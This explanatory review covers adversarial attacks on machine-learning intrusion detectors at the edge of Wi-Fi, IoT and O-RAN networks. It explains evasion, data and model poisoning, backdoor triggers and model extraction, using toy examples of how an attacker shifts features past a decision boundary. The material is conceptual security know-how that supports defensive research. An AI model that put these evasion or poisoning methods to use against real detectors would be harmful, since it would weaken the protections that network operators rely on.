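# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning intrusion detection at the edge of wireless networks

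## Learned intrusion detectors at the edge of wireless networks

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or a device and raises an alert when activity looks hostile. In many recent designs, a machine-learning model trained on examples of normal and hostile traffic makes that judgement. Engineers increasingly place these models at the network edge rather than in a central data centre. The edge is the equipment nearest the connected devices, such as Wi-Fi access points, Internet of Things (IoT) gateways and cellular base stations.

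Many devices at the edge cannot protect themselves. Zachos, Essop and colleagues, in *Generating IoT Edge Network Datasets based on the TON_IoT Telemetry Dataset*, attribute the vulnerability of IoT devices to their limited resources and their variety. A cheap sensor has no room for security software, and no single product would suit sensors, cameras and door locks alike. But their traffic passes through a gateway, which can run a detector for them. Copying every packet to a data centre instead uses bandwidth, delays the alert and can reveal a good deal about a household or a hospital ward. Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, describe ways to train models while leaving such data where it was produced.

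### Signatures, anomalies and classifiers

Traditional network IDSs such as Snort and Suricata compare traffic with a stored list of known attack patterns, called signatures. Ahmad, Ahmad and Niyaz (2025), in *Lightweight CNN-Based Wi-Fi Intrusion Detection Using 2D Traffic Representations*, point out that this works against known threats but does badly against new ones, which have no signature yet. Hand-written rules are still attractive on small machines because they need little computing power. *Improving Service Availability in KubeEdge-Based Architectures Using Lightweight Intrusion Detection* (2026) proposes a short list of such rules for Raspberry Pi-class computers, including one that flags processes using too much memory, with no learning involved.

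An anomaly detector builds a model of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it can detect attacks that nobody has seen before. But unusual activity is often harmless, and a new printer or a software update can set off an alert.

A learned classifier is trained on records labelled benign or attack. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model then gives each new record a score. Unlike a list of rules, it can weigh dozens of measurements at once, in combinations that no analyst would write by hand. Ahmad and colleagues also credit learned models with catching attacks absent from their training data. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this, within limits. It reports a test of a small decision tree on a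 day of traffic in which 89% of the attack records belonged to families absent from the training data. The tree missed 3.1% of the attack traffic, against 0.17% in a test on more familiar attacks, and raised false alarms on only 0.4% of the benign traffic. But all of these attacks were floods, and the authors suspect that the new families shared their packet lengths and timing with the old ones, so the result doesn't show whether the tree would catch a wholly different type of attack.

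### From packet to alert

Alemayehu and colleagues ran their detector on a Siemens industrial gateway to look for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. They documented each stage, so readers can follow a single flow from start to finish.

A switch on the boundary between the plant's network and the office network sends the gateway a copy of all traffic that crosses it. Software on the gateway then groups the packets into flows, each of which is one conversation between two endpoints. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes how CICFlowMeter, the common tool for this, works. The first packet determines which direction counts as forward. The tool then computes packet counts, packet sizes and the gaps between packets for each direction. A TCP flow ends when the connection closes, and a UDP flow,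 which has no formal ending, ends after a timeout. The tool outputs each flow as one row of more than 80 numbers.

The model receives only these numbers, called features, which do not include the content of the messages. Senders can try to fool the model because they control the packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

Preprocessing converts raw features into a form a model can use. Alemayehu and colleagues first remove addresses, port numbers and timestamps, because a model could otherwise learn little more than how to recognise the attacking machine in the laboratory. On one dataset they then cut 77 candidate features to 47 by dropping those that hardly vary or nearly duplicate another. They rescale each remaining feature by subtracting its median and dividing by its interquartile range, so that a byte count in the millions does not outweigh a flag count of two.

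Two models score the result. A small recurrent neural network takes the 16 most recent flows together, and a decision tree with at most five yes-or-no tests takes only the latest. The final score is a weighted average,

$$p = a\,p_{\text{network}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{tree}},$$

and the software raises an alert when $p$ reaches a threshold. The authors choose the weight $a$ and the threshold on held-back data, so as to catch as many attacks as possible while flagging no more than a fixed share of the benign traffic, for instance 1%.

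The alert goes to a security operations centre, with the tree's tests attached as an explanation. The pipeline stops there because the gateway holds only a copy of the traffic and so cannot block anything. Other systems act on the alert themselves, so their mistakes do more harm. The gateway in *A Secure Edge Gateway Architecture for Wi-Fi-Enabled IoT* (2026) runs on a Raspberry Pi, and a false positive can cause it to block legitimate traffic.

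Claims about speed need some care here, because a model's computing time is only the last part of the time to detection. Alemayehu and colleagues write the delay as

$$T_{\text{det}} = T_{\text{exp}} + T_{\text{fill}} + T_{\text{inf}},$$

where $T_{\text{exp}}$ is the wait until a flow ends and its record exists, $T_{\text{fill}}$ the wait until the 16-flow window reflects the attack, and $T_{\text{inf}}$ the computation. On the gateway the computation averaged 2.9 milliseconds. Filling the window took up to 47 milliseconds at 340 flows per second. They did not measure $T_{\text{exp}}$, which for a slow attack that holds its connections open is about as long as the timeout and outweighs the other two.

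### Detection rate, false positives and precision

A true positive (TP) is an attack that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that it misses. A false positive (FP) is benign traffic that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is benign traffic that it does not flag. The standard measures of detector performance are all calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
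|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, true-positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacks that the detector flags |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign traffic that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alerts that are real attacks |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low |

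Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, is the least useful measure when attacks are rare. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) uses industrial datasets, one of which has attacks in 7.3% of its records. A program that never raised an alert would be 92.7% accurate on that dataset.

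Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is hostile, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)},$$

with TPR the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Take the figures of Alemayehu and colleagues. At 340 flows per second the gateway handles about 1.2 million flows an hour, and if one in a thousand is hostile, that makes some 1,200 attack flows. The detector catches nearly all of them. With a false-positive rate of about 0.6% it also flags some 7,400 benign flows, so precision is 14% and six alerts in seven are false. When the authors tightened the limit on false positives from 1% to 0.1%, false alerts fell to roughly 300 an hour and precision rose to 79%, while the share of missed attacks went up only from 0.08% to 0.11%. In their tests the choice of threshold mattered far more than the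 choice of model.

### What Wi-Fi changes

An attacker has to connect to a wired network before attacking it, but anyone within range of a wireless network can transmit and listen. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) attributes jamming and eavesdropping to this shared, broadcast medium. The paper adds that the channel, traffic and interference all change over time, which widens the gap between a model's training data and the data it later receives. Devices also join and leave as people carry them around, so even a network with no attackers has no fixed membership for a detector to learn.

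The inputs also differ, because Wi-Fi devices exchange management frames as well as ordinary data. These are short messages for finding, joining and leaving a network. In a deauthentication attack, an attacker forges such messages to disconnect devices. Newer standards protect some management frames cryptographically, but this has only partly helped. Dalal, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *A Wireless Intrusion Detection System for 802.11 WPA3 Networks*, launched nine attacks on a testbed that used WPA3, then the latest Wi-Fi security certification. The enterprise access point was vulnerable to eight of them, and the IDS that came with the testbed detected none. The University of the Aegean's *AWID3* (2021), a public collection of recorded Wi-Fi attacks, similarly showed that management-frame attacks could still disconnect older devices when the protection was switched on.

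Ahmad and colleagues trained their detector on AWID3, using the seven attack types in the dataset that target the Wi-Fi link itself. The detector analyzes individual frames instead of flows. They kept 16 of the 253 features, including the frame's length, its type, whether it is a retransmission, the channel frequency and the received signal strength. In preprocessing, they scaled most of these features to between −1 and 1.

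The model is a convolutional neural network, a design made for images, so the software takes the less usual step of turning the 16 numbers into a greyscale picture of 16 by 16 pixels. It treats each number as the cosine of an angle $\phi$ and gives the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the value $\cos(\phi_i + \phi_j)$, so every pixel combines a pair of features. The network has about 11,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 62 million in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier.

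On about 1.05 million test frames, the detector reached 99.93% accuracy, 99.90% precision, a 99.56% detection rate and an F1 of 99.73%. The features probably contributed more to this result than the pictures did. The same network still reached an F1 of 99.25% when the 16 numbers were simply laid out in shifted rows. The paper also cites earlier work in which an ensemble of decision trees reached 99.52% from 16 Wi-Fi header features, though on a three-way version of the task.

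The test was also easier than detection on a real network would be. The AWID3 recordings contain about 38 normal frames for every attack frame, but the researchers reduced this to about eight to keep training manageable. Their results imply roughly one false alarm per 8,000 normal frames. Even at that low rate, precision would drop to about 89% if one frame in a thousand were an attack. They also pooled the recordings before dividing the frames into training and test sets, so frames from one attack session can appear in both. They measured the speed of 48 microseconds per frame on a workstation with a graphics card, and left running the model on Wi-Fi routers to future work.

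### Detection in mobile networks

Much of the research on learned detection in mobile networks concerns O-RAN, a design that splits the traditional single-vendor base station into parts connected by open interfaces. *From Description to Detection* (2025) describes these parts as a central unit, a distributed unit and a radio unit, with two controllers above them. The near-real-time controller works in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second and hosts third-party programs called xApps. The non-real-time controller handles slower tasks through programs called rApps and sends policies to the near-real-time controller. The models inside these apps work on radio and network measurements, which *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) says include throughput, packet loss and the power and quality of the received signal. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for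 ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) explains that the operator gives an xApp an identity and permissions before it can run, after which it can read measurements or influence how the network behaves. Some xApps are intrusion detectors. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) presents xApps that protect the radio network against jamming and signalling storms, which are overloads of control messages.

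### Limits of small hardware

*LUT-Compiled Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Lightweight DoS Detection on IoT Edge Devices* (2026) specifies that a detector must classify each flow in under a millisecond, use a model smaller than 10 MB, and run without a graphics processor. Flows often arrive one at a time, so the detector cannot gain speed by processing them in large batches.

Learned detectors can easily be made small enough for edge devices. Designers of models for very small devices commonly allow 250 to 500 KB. The four detectors of Hakim and colleagues take up between 4.7 and 7.9 KB and need 0.11 to 0.40 milliseconds per sample. The neural network of Alemayehu and colleagues would take up 183 KB at full precision, but the running program occupied 31 MB on the gateway, presumably mostly for the software around the model.

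Throughput is a tighter constraint. One thread on the gateway's four-core Arm processor produces 345 scores per second, barely more than the 340 flows per second in the live tests. Four threads raise this to 1,100, and the authors calculate that scoring only every fourth window would let a single thread handle about 1,380 flows per second with little loss of accuracy. A Raspberry Pi 5 ran the same model almost five times as fast. The gateway takes 2.9 milliseconds per score, missing the sub-millisecond target, but this matters less for a sensor that works on a copy of the traffic than for one that holds packets until it has classified them. The model accounts for only part of the total time. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026), whose experiments also use a Raspberry Pi 5, times processing, detection and data transport separately.

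A common way to save memory is to store the model's weights as 8-bit integers. When Alemayehu and colleagues did this, at least 99.97% of decisions stayed the same, but on one dataset the false-positive rate rose from 0.97% to 1.08%, above the 1% limit they had set. They advise choosing the threshold again after converting the weights.

The work of updating a detector is harder to reduce. Sagduyu and colleagues describe pre-trained models as the usual practice in wireless security. They note that retraining from scratch takes substantial resources, and that training only on newly discovered signals can make a network forget the old ones. A detector may therefore run unchanged for a long time while the traffic around it shifts. Federated learning spreads training across devices. As Ferrag and colleagues describe it in their survey of edge learning, each device trains on its own data and sends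 only the resulting model update to a server, which combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back for another round.

### Where the data come from

Organisations seldom release recordings of real attacks for privacy reasons, so much of the evidence in this field rests on a few staged datasets. AWID3 comes from a physical laboratory laid out like a company's Wi-Fi network. The laboratory had 16 devices and virtual machines, ten of them ordinary laptops and phones, and one laptop for the attacker. According to the University of the Aegean's *Wireless Datasets* page, AWID3 covers enterprise WPA2 security, protected management frames and Wi-Fi 5, whereas its predecessor, AWID2, used WEP, a much older form of Wi-Fi encryption.

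The TON_IoT dataset, from UNSW Canberra in Australia, covers three layers of equipment: IoT devices at the edge, gateways and virtual machines in the middle, and cloud services. It combines readings from more than ten sensors with network traffic and the activity logs of Windows and Linux machines. Its attack labels are based on the addresses of the attacking machines and the times when they were active. For *Edge-IIoTset*, Ferrag, Friha and colleagues built a seven-layer industrial testbed with more than ten types of sensor, from water level to heart rate, and ran 14 attacks against it. They narrowed 1,176 candidate features to 61.

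CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has no wireless component. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity used Amazon's cloud to simulate a company with 30 servers and 420 machines in five departments, along with 50 attacking machines. Scripts generated the office traffic from statistical profiles of human users, and the institute labeled the traffic using the attack schedule together with addresses and ports.

Staged attacks are easy to label, but they can also be easy to detect. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, warns that simulation artefacts make detection easy in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Alemayehu and colleagues audited Edge-IIoTset for their own flood-detection task and found that 99.8% of the test records had the same feature values as a training record. A decision tree given only identifying columns, such as ports and sequence numbers, reached an F1 of 99.90%, so a model can score almost perfectly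 on this dataset without learning to recognise attack behaviour. Hakim and colleagues' four models reached an F1 of 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset but did poorly on two other industrial networks.

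## Kinds of attack on a learned detector

An adversary can interfere with the data used to train a learned detector or with the live traffic it scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for such attacks under the name adversarial machine learning. Its most recent final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines attacks on models that, like an intrusion classifier, only map an input to a label. A new draft (NIST, 2026), released on 9 November with comments due by 18 December, concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI programs that take actions on their own. Both documents sort attacks by the stage of the model's life they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

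The 2025 edition lists three attacker goals. An integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. The operator of an intrusion detector will notice an intrusion that raised no alert, a flood of false alarms that buries the real ones, or a detector that has become too inaccurate to use.

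| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | Effect on the detector | Goal in NIST's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Changes the traffic | Misses an intrusion or raises a false alarm | Integrity |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Corrupts training data or model updates | Loses accuracy in general | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Corrupts training data or model updates | Errs on a few chosen inputs | Integrity |
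| Backdoor poisoning | Training and use | Plants a trigger in training, then sends traffic that contains it | Errs only when the trigger is present | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Use | Queries the model or observes the hardware | None directly, but the attacker gains a copy | Privacy |

### Evasion

Let $x$ be some hostile traffic, $F$ the software that computes features from it and $M$ the trained model. The attacker replaces $x$ with altered traffic $x'$. Evasion succeeds when

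$$M(F(x)) \neq M(F(x')),$$

with the hostile purpose of $x$ preserved in $x'$. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* puts the same condition into its definition, so *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) would not count a password-guessing attack that slips past the detector but can no longer guess passwords.

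An altered input can easily satisfy the inequality and no longer work as an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reviews 61 papers and describes one attack generator that cut the accuracy of seven types of classifier from 70% to 1%. Its designers had committed to preserving the features that make each attack work, but the review found that they had altered two of them. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show whether the altered traffic would still have done harm. Most of the early experiments edited the model's input numbers directly and never produced any traffic.

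An attacker can also reverse evasion by sending harmless traffic that the model labels as hostile, either to exhaust the analysts or to make an automatic gateway block a legitimate device. The purpose of $x'$ is then to trigger an alert.

NIST separates targeted evasion, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the detector gives, from untargeted evasion, in which any wrong label will do. A detector that names the type of attack still raises an alert when it mistakes one kind of flood for another, so an intruder who wants to stay hidden needs one particular wrong label, "benign".

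### High accuracy with a small margin

A detector can be right about every record in its test set and still be easy to evade. Take a model with two abstract features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes a weighted sum and raises an alert when

$$3z_1 + 4z_2 > 3.5.$$

The records that score exactly 3.5 form a straight line, the decision boundary. A record's distance from that line is the difference between its score and 3.5, divided by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$.

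Suppose benign records cluster around (0.45, 0.45) and attacks around (0.55, 0.55), with no record more than 0.05 from the centre of its cluster. The centres score 3.15 and 3.85, and each lies 0.07 from the boundary, so every record falls on the correct side and the model is 100% accurate. Lowering both features of the central attack record by 0.06, to (0.49, 0.49), reduces its score to 3.43, and the model classifies the record as benign.

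If the clusters had been centred on (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), the same model would still have had perfect accuracy, but the attacker would have had to lower both features by more than 0.3. Accuracy counts the records on the right side of the boundary, regardless of their distance from it. The near-perfect result that Ahmad and colleagues obtained on Wi-Fi frames therefore does not show how well their detector would perform against someone trying to fool it.

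For comparison, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests changes of up to 0.1 in scaled features. It argues that an attacker could plausibly change packet timing, sizes or counts by that much, but acknowledges that not every such change corresponds to a possible network flow. Limits on which features can change make the toy model harder to evade. If the attack stops working when $z_2$ falls, the attacker can lower only $z_1$, and has to lower it by about 0.12 instead of 0.05. If the attack depends on both features, the attacker can't evade the model.

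Real detectors use dozens of features, so tiny shifts in each can add up to a large change in the score. If an attacker shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the most damaging direction, the score of a linear model moves by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$. Extra features make the detector more vulnerable mainly when they carry weight but do little to separate attacks from benign traffic, because a feature that separates the two cleanly also widens the margin between them.

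### Poisoning and backdoors

Unlike an evasion attack, which changes the traffic but not the model, a poisoning attack changes the model by altering its training data. Let $M = A(D)$, where $A$ is the training procedure and $D$ is the training set. If the attacker changes $D$ to $D'$, training produces $M' = A(D')$, which may label an unaltered attack $x$ differently from $M$.

Suppose an attacker adds mislabelled records to the toy model's training set, and retraining moves the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0. The central attack record still scores 3.85, but the model now classifies it and most of its cluster as benign. All the benign records are still classified correctly.

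Vassilev and colleagues call an attack data poisoning when the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning when the attacker tampers with the model or its parameters. Model poisoning is a particular concern in federated learning, where a compromised device can send a corrupted update to the server. Clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can add or alter examples but doesn't control their labels, are harder to carry out but often more realistic.

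A backdoor is a result of poisoning that leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen trigger appears. For ordinary traffic $x$, $M'(F(x)) = M(F(x))$. For hostile traffic $x_t$ that contains the trigger, $M'(F(x_t))$ is "benign". A routine accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor because its records do not contain the trigger. The attacker generally needs to reach both the training data and the later traffic, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues find in no other class of attack. Someone who controls the training code can also use it to plant a backdoor.

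NIST's goals fit poisoned detectors less neatly than the table suggests, because its 2025 edition files two opposite failures under availability. In one case, researchers poisoned a spam filter so that it rejected legitimate mail, which is a false-alarm attack. In the other, poisoning made a detector for industrial control systems miss real attacks. The label "availability attack" doesn't distinguish the two, so a study of a poisoned intrusion detector should report the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately.

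### Model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker learns the structure or parameters of a model, usually by submitting inputs and recording the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that queries cannot produce an exact copy, but a model that behaves similarly can be enough for an attacker. Attackers can also extract a model without queries. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware that ran them. An edge device in a corridor or on a lamp post is more exposed to such measurement than a server in a locked data centre.

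Extraction doesn't itself make the detector miss anything, but an attacker with a good copy can search for evasive inputs in private and then try them on the original. Vassilev and colleagues say extraction is often a step towards other attacks. Their privacy category also includes membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training set. This can harm the people whose data was used, but it doesn't affect detection.

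### White-box, gray-box and black-box knowledge

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. Few real intruders know that much, but researchers assume this knowledge to test a model against the worst case.

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it. Some models return a confidence score, which shows the attacker whether a change to the input has helped. Others return only a label, so the attacker has to find the decision boundary by trial and error.

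Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may hold data similar to the training data and know which features the model uses. Vassilev and colleagues single out knowledge of the features as important in cybersecurity, where software computes them before the model is trained. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* gives its attacker full access to the neural networks it tests, but only gray-box access to a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. To attack the random forest, the attacker trains a surrogate, or stand-in model, on similar data and relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

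The same paper argues that a model which withstands white-box attacks must also withstand weaker black-box ones. This is true of the best possible white-box attack, but not necessarily of the particular method a researcher ran. Many attack methods follow the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Vassilev and colleagues recount how several defences appeared to work because they obscured those gradients, until an attack designed to get around this defeated them.

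### Other names for the same attacks

Papers on intrusion detection often use different terms. Alatwi and Morisset sort attack strategies into evasion, poisoning and "oracle". An oracle attack consults the model for answers, so the term corresponds roughly to extraction and other query attacks. It also appears among the keywords of NIST's *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 draft superseded by Oprea and Vassilev's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023). In *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024) call evasion "test-time evasion" and extraction "reverse engineering". They also define black-box knowledge as zero, while NIST allows a minimal amount. Two results labelled "black-box" may therefore assume different attackers, and readers have to check what each study assumed the attacker knew.

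*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* describes a backdoor as a combination of evasion and poisoning, while NIST classes it as a form of poisoning. Both give the same account of how the attack works, but a survey's count of each type of attack will depend on which classification it uses.

Sources disagree on whether poisoning is limited to the training stage. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes to NIST a definition that covers crafted samples in "training or inference data", but NIST's 2025 glossary limits the term to training. The broader definition suits a detector that looks up documents while it runs, because an attacker can corrupt those documents without access to the training set. The glossary uses a separate term, resource control, for the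 ability to control material that a model consults during use.

### Failures that are not attacks on the model

Vassilev and colleagues limit adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of a system. Under this definition, there has to be an adversary, and the attack has to work through something the model learned from data.

Ordinary jamming fails the second test because it drowns out a radio link whether or not anyone has installed a detector, and a good detector will report it. Jamming passes the test if the attacker shapes the signal so that a model misreads it.

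Concept drift (a change in the traffic over time) and misconfiguration (such as keeping an old alert threshold after converting a model to 8-bit weights) do not involve an adversary. NIST leaves such design and implementation flaws out of its taxonomy, even though they can do as much damage as an attack.

Attackers were evading intrusion detectors before those detectors used machine learning. Networks split messages into packets, and a sensor has to reassemble them before it can search for a signature. Attackers exploited differences in how the sensor and the receiving computer reassembled the same packets, so that the sensor checked one message while the victim received another. In the notation above, the error arises in $F$, before any model is involved. A learned detector can inherit this weakness if its feature software reassembles packets wrongly, and the inequality for evasion would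 then hold. But retraining $M$ would not help, because the fault is in the feature software. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security* (Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction by excluding attacks on purely rule-based products from its survey.

An attacker who simply slows down is harder to classify, but doing so to avoid detection is evasion, even if it involves no mathematics. Suppose someone guessing passwords spreads the attempts over a week, and the detector no longer raises an alert. The guessing still works, the detector's label has changed, and the attacker slowed down to avoid detection. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers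 had made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring instead of optimisation.

Slowing a flood may not count as evasion, because a flood does its damage through volume. Alatwi and Morisset report an experiment in which changing three traffic characteristics, including packet rate, cut the detection of one kind of flood from 100% to 0%. This counts as evasion only if the altered flood could still overwhelm its target. If it could not, the detector was arguably right not to flag it. If an attack was slow from the outset for reasons unrelated to the detector, the attacker has altered nothing and the miss is an ordinary false negative.

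Overloading the detector is another borderline case. A small gateway can score only so many flows per second, and an attacker who sent many more would leave some unexamined. This exploits limited computing power and would work equally well against a list of rules. NIST does recognise an energy-latency attack, in which the adversary finds inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time or energy. A small network that performs the same arithmetic on every record gives an attacker little opportunity to do this.

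If a firmware update makes a thousand thermostats contact a new server every minute, an anomaly detector trained on their earlier traffic may flag all of them. Analysts see a flood of false alarms, as they would in a deliberate attack, but the cause is drift. The operator will probably retrain the detector on the new traffic, and an adversary who has been hiding hostile connections in that traffic could then poison the detector by training it to accept them. Vassilev and colleagues report the same vulnerability in industrial plants, where operators retrain detectors because sensor readings drift and an attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor while the new data is being collected. To distinguish drift from these attacks, an operator needs evidence beyond the alerts, such as the manufacturer's release notes or a record of where the training data came from.

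### Early history, 1988 to 2019

Vassilev and colleagues date early instances of evasion to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that crafted messages could defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

The subject grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The paper called the altered images "adversarial examples". The same images often fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different pictures. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method in the same year for classifiers that separate malicious inputs from benign ones.

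Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers also have this weakness, which many readers had thought peculiar to deep networks, and that a model can have it despite excellent test results. The weakness has persisted through a decade of proposed remedies. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the finding to most convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and which Ahmad and colleagues used for Wi-Fi.

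Ibitoye, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019) believed their paper, *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, was the first study of adversarial attacks on IoT intrusion detection. They used a reduced version of BoT-IoT, a dataset of simulated IoT traffic from UNSW Canberra, with about 3.6 million records. Their detector was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 16 units, which sorted records into normal traffic and four types of attack. They assumed white-box access and edited the input numbers using three gradient-based methods. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 24%, 18% and 31% under the three methods. They called this a "reliability attack" because they accepted any wrong label. NIST would call it untargeted evasion.

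They also tested a self-normalizing network, which keeps the signals between its layers on a steady scale. It was less accurate on clean data but resisted the attacks better. Leaving the features unscaled made both networks more resistant, but again less accurate on clean data. Part of that resistance may come from the units of measurement, since an edit of a given size barely changes a feature whose values run into the thousands.

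The large drops in accuracy are weaker evidence of missed intrusions than they look. Of roughly 733,700 test records, only 107 were normal traffic, and nearly all the rest were DDoS or single-source denial-of-service floods. A program that answered "DDoS" every time would have scored 52.5%, well above the network's score under attack. Accuracy on such a test mostly reflects how well a model tells one flood from another, and the paper does not report how many attack records the network classified as normal. Mistaking a DDoS record for a single-source flood counts as an error, but an operator would still have received an alert.

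## What an attacker must know and control

In a 2019 experiment by Ibitoye and colleagues, the attacker knew every detail of the neural network and could change its inputs freely. A real intruder sends traffic from outside and usually cannot see the model or its alerts. Researchers disagree about how much an operator can learn from such experiments.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that many published attacks require access that no outsider would have. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) disagreed with the view that every learned detector is unreliable, and worried that the number of papers on such attacks might persuade defenders of it. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning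 based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, however, defends tests on the input numbers as standard practice, because they measure the model's robustness separately from which packets an attacker can manipulate.

### Editing the numbers or changing the traffic

In a feature-space attack, the attacker adds an edit $e$ to the numbers after the feature software $F$ has computed them from the traffic $x$, so the output of the model $M$ is

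$$M(F(x)+e).$$

In a problem-space attack, the attacker changes the traffic, and $F$ then computes the features from the altered version:

$$M(F(x+e)).$$

In this second expression, $e$ stands for a change to the packets, such as their number, size or timing. The plus sign is shorthand, since traffic is not a list of numbers.

To carry out a feature-space attack on a working detector, an attacker would have to change the features in the gateway's memory after the software computes them and before they reach the model. An attacker with that much control could suppress the alert instead. Attackers without it have to find traffic that produces the features they need.

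This difficulty hardly arises with images, because the pixels are already the model's input and an edited image is still a valid image. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* that $F$ is neither invertible nor differentiable for network traffic. Many packet sequences produce the same averages, and many combinations of averages correspond to no packet sequence. The model's gradients also can't be propagated back through $F$, so an attacker can't use them directly to work out how to change the packets.

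An invented flow of ten packets carries 6,000 bytes in nine seconds, so its mean packet size is 600 bytes and its mean gap is one second. Suppose a gradient method finds that the detector would miss this flow if the mean size were 500 bytes and everything else stayed the same. No such flow can exist, because ten packets averaging 500 bytes carry only 5,000 bytes. The sender could spread the 6,000 bytes over 12 packets, but at the same pace the flow would then last 11 seconds, and the detector would score a different record from the one the gradient method found.

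*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about real flow records, in which packet counts constrain the ratio of bytes to packets, and acknowledges that none of its five attacks respects such limits. It contrasts flow records with phishing, where the attacker builds the whole web page and can change most of the features a detector measures.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises work by Pierazzi and colleagues, who named the unwanted changes to the packet count and duration side-effect features. These changes can raise or lower the score. In the toy model of the previous section, lowering $z_1$ by 0.12 would bring the central attack record's score to 3.49, just under the threshold of 3.5. If the same change to the traffic also raised $z_2$ by 0.1, the score would end at 3.89, above its starting value.

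### Limits on what the sender can change

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must still work and look plausible, and the change must survive preprocessing. For example, Alemayehu and colleagues dropped 30 of 77 candidate features before training on one dataset, so an attacker who altered only those 30 would have achieved nothing.

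A sender can't control every feature of its traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) assumes that an attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol frames the exchange. Its tests therefore change only 42 features, mostly the sizes, counts and timing of outgoing packets. The attacker only partly controls a few of these, because totals for a whole flow include the victim's replies. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) sorts features into those a sender can change directly, those it can only influence and those it can't affect. It says earlier studies did not specify which features belong to which group.

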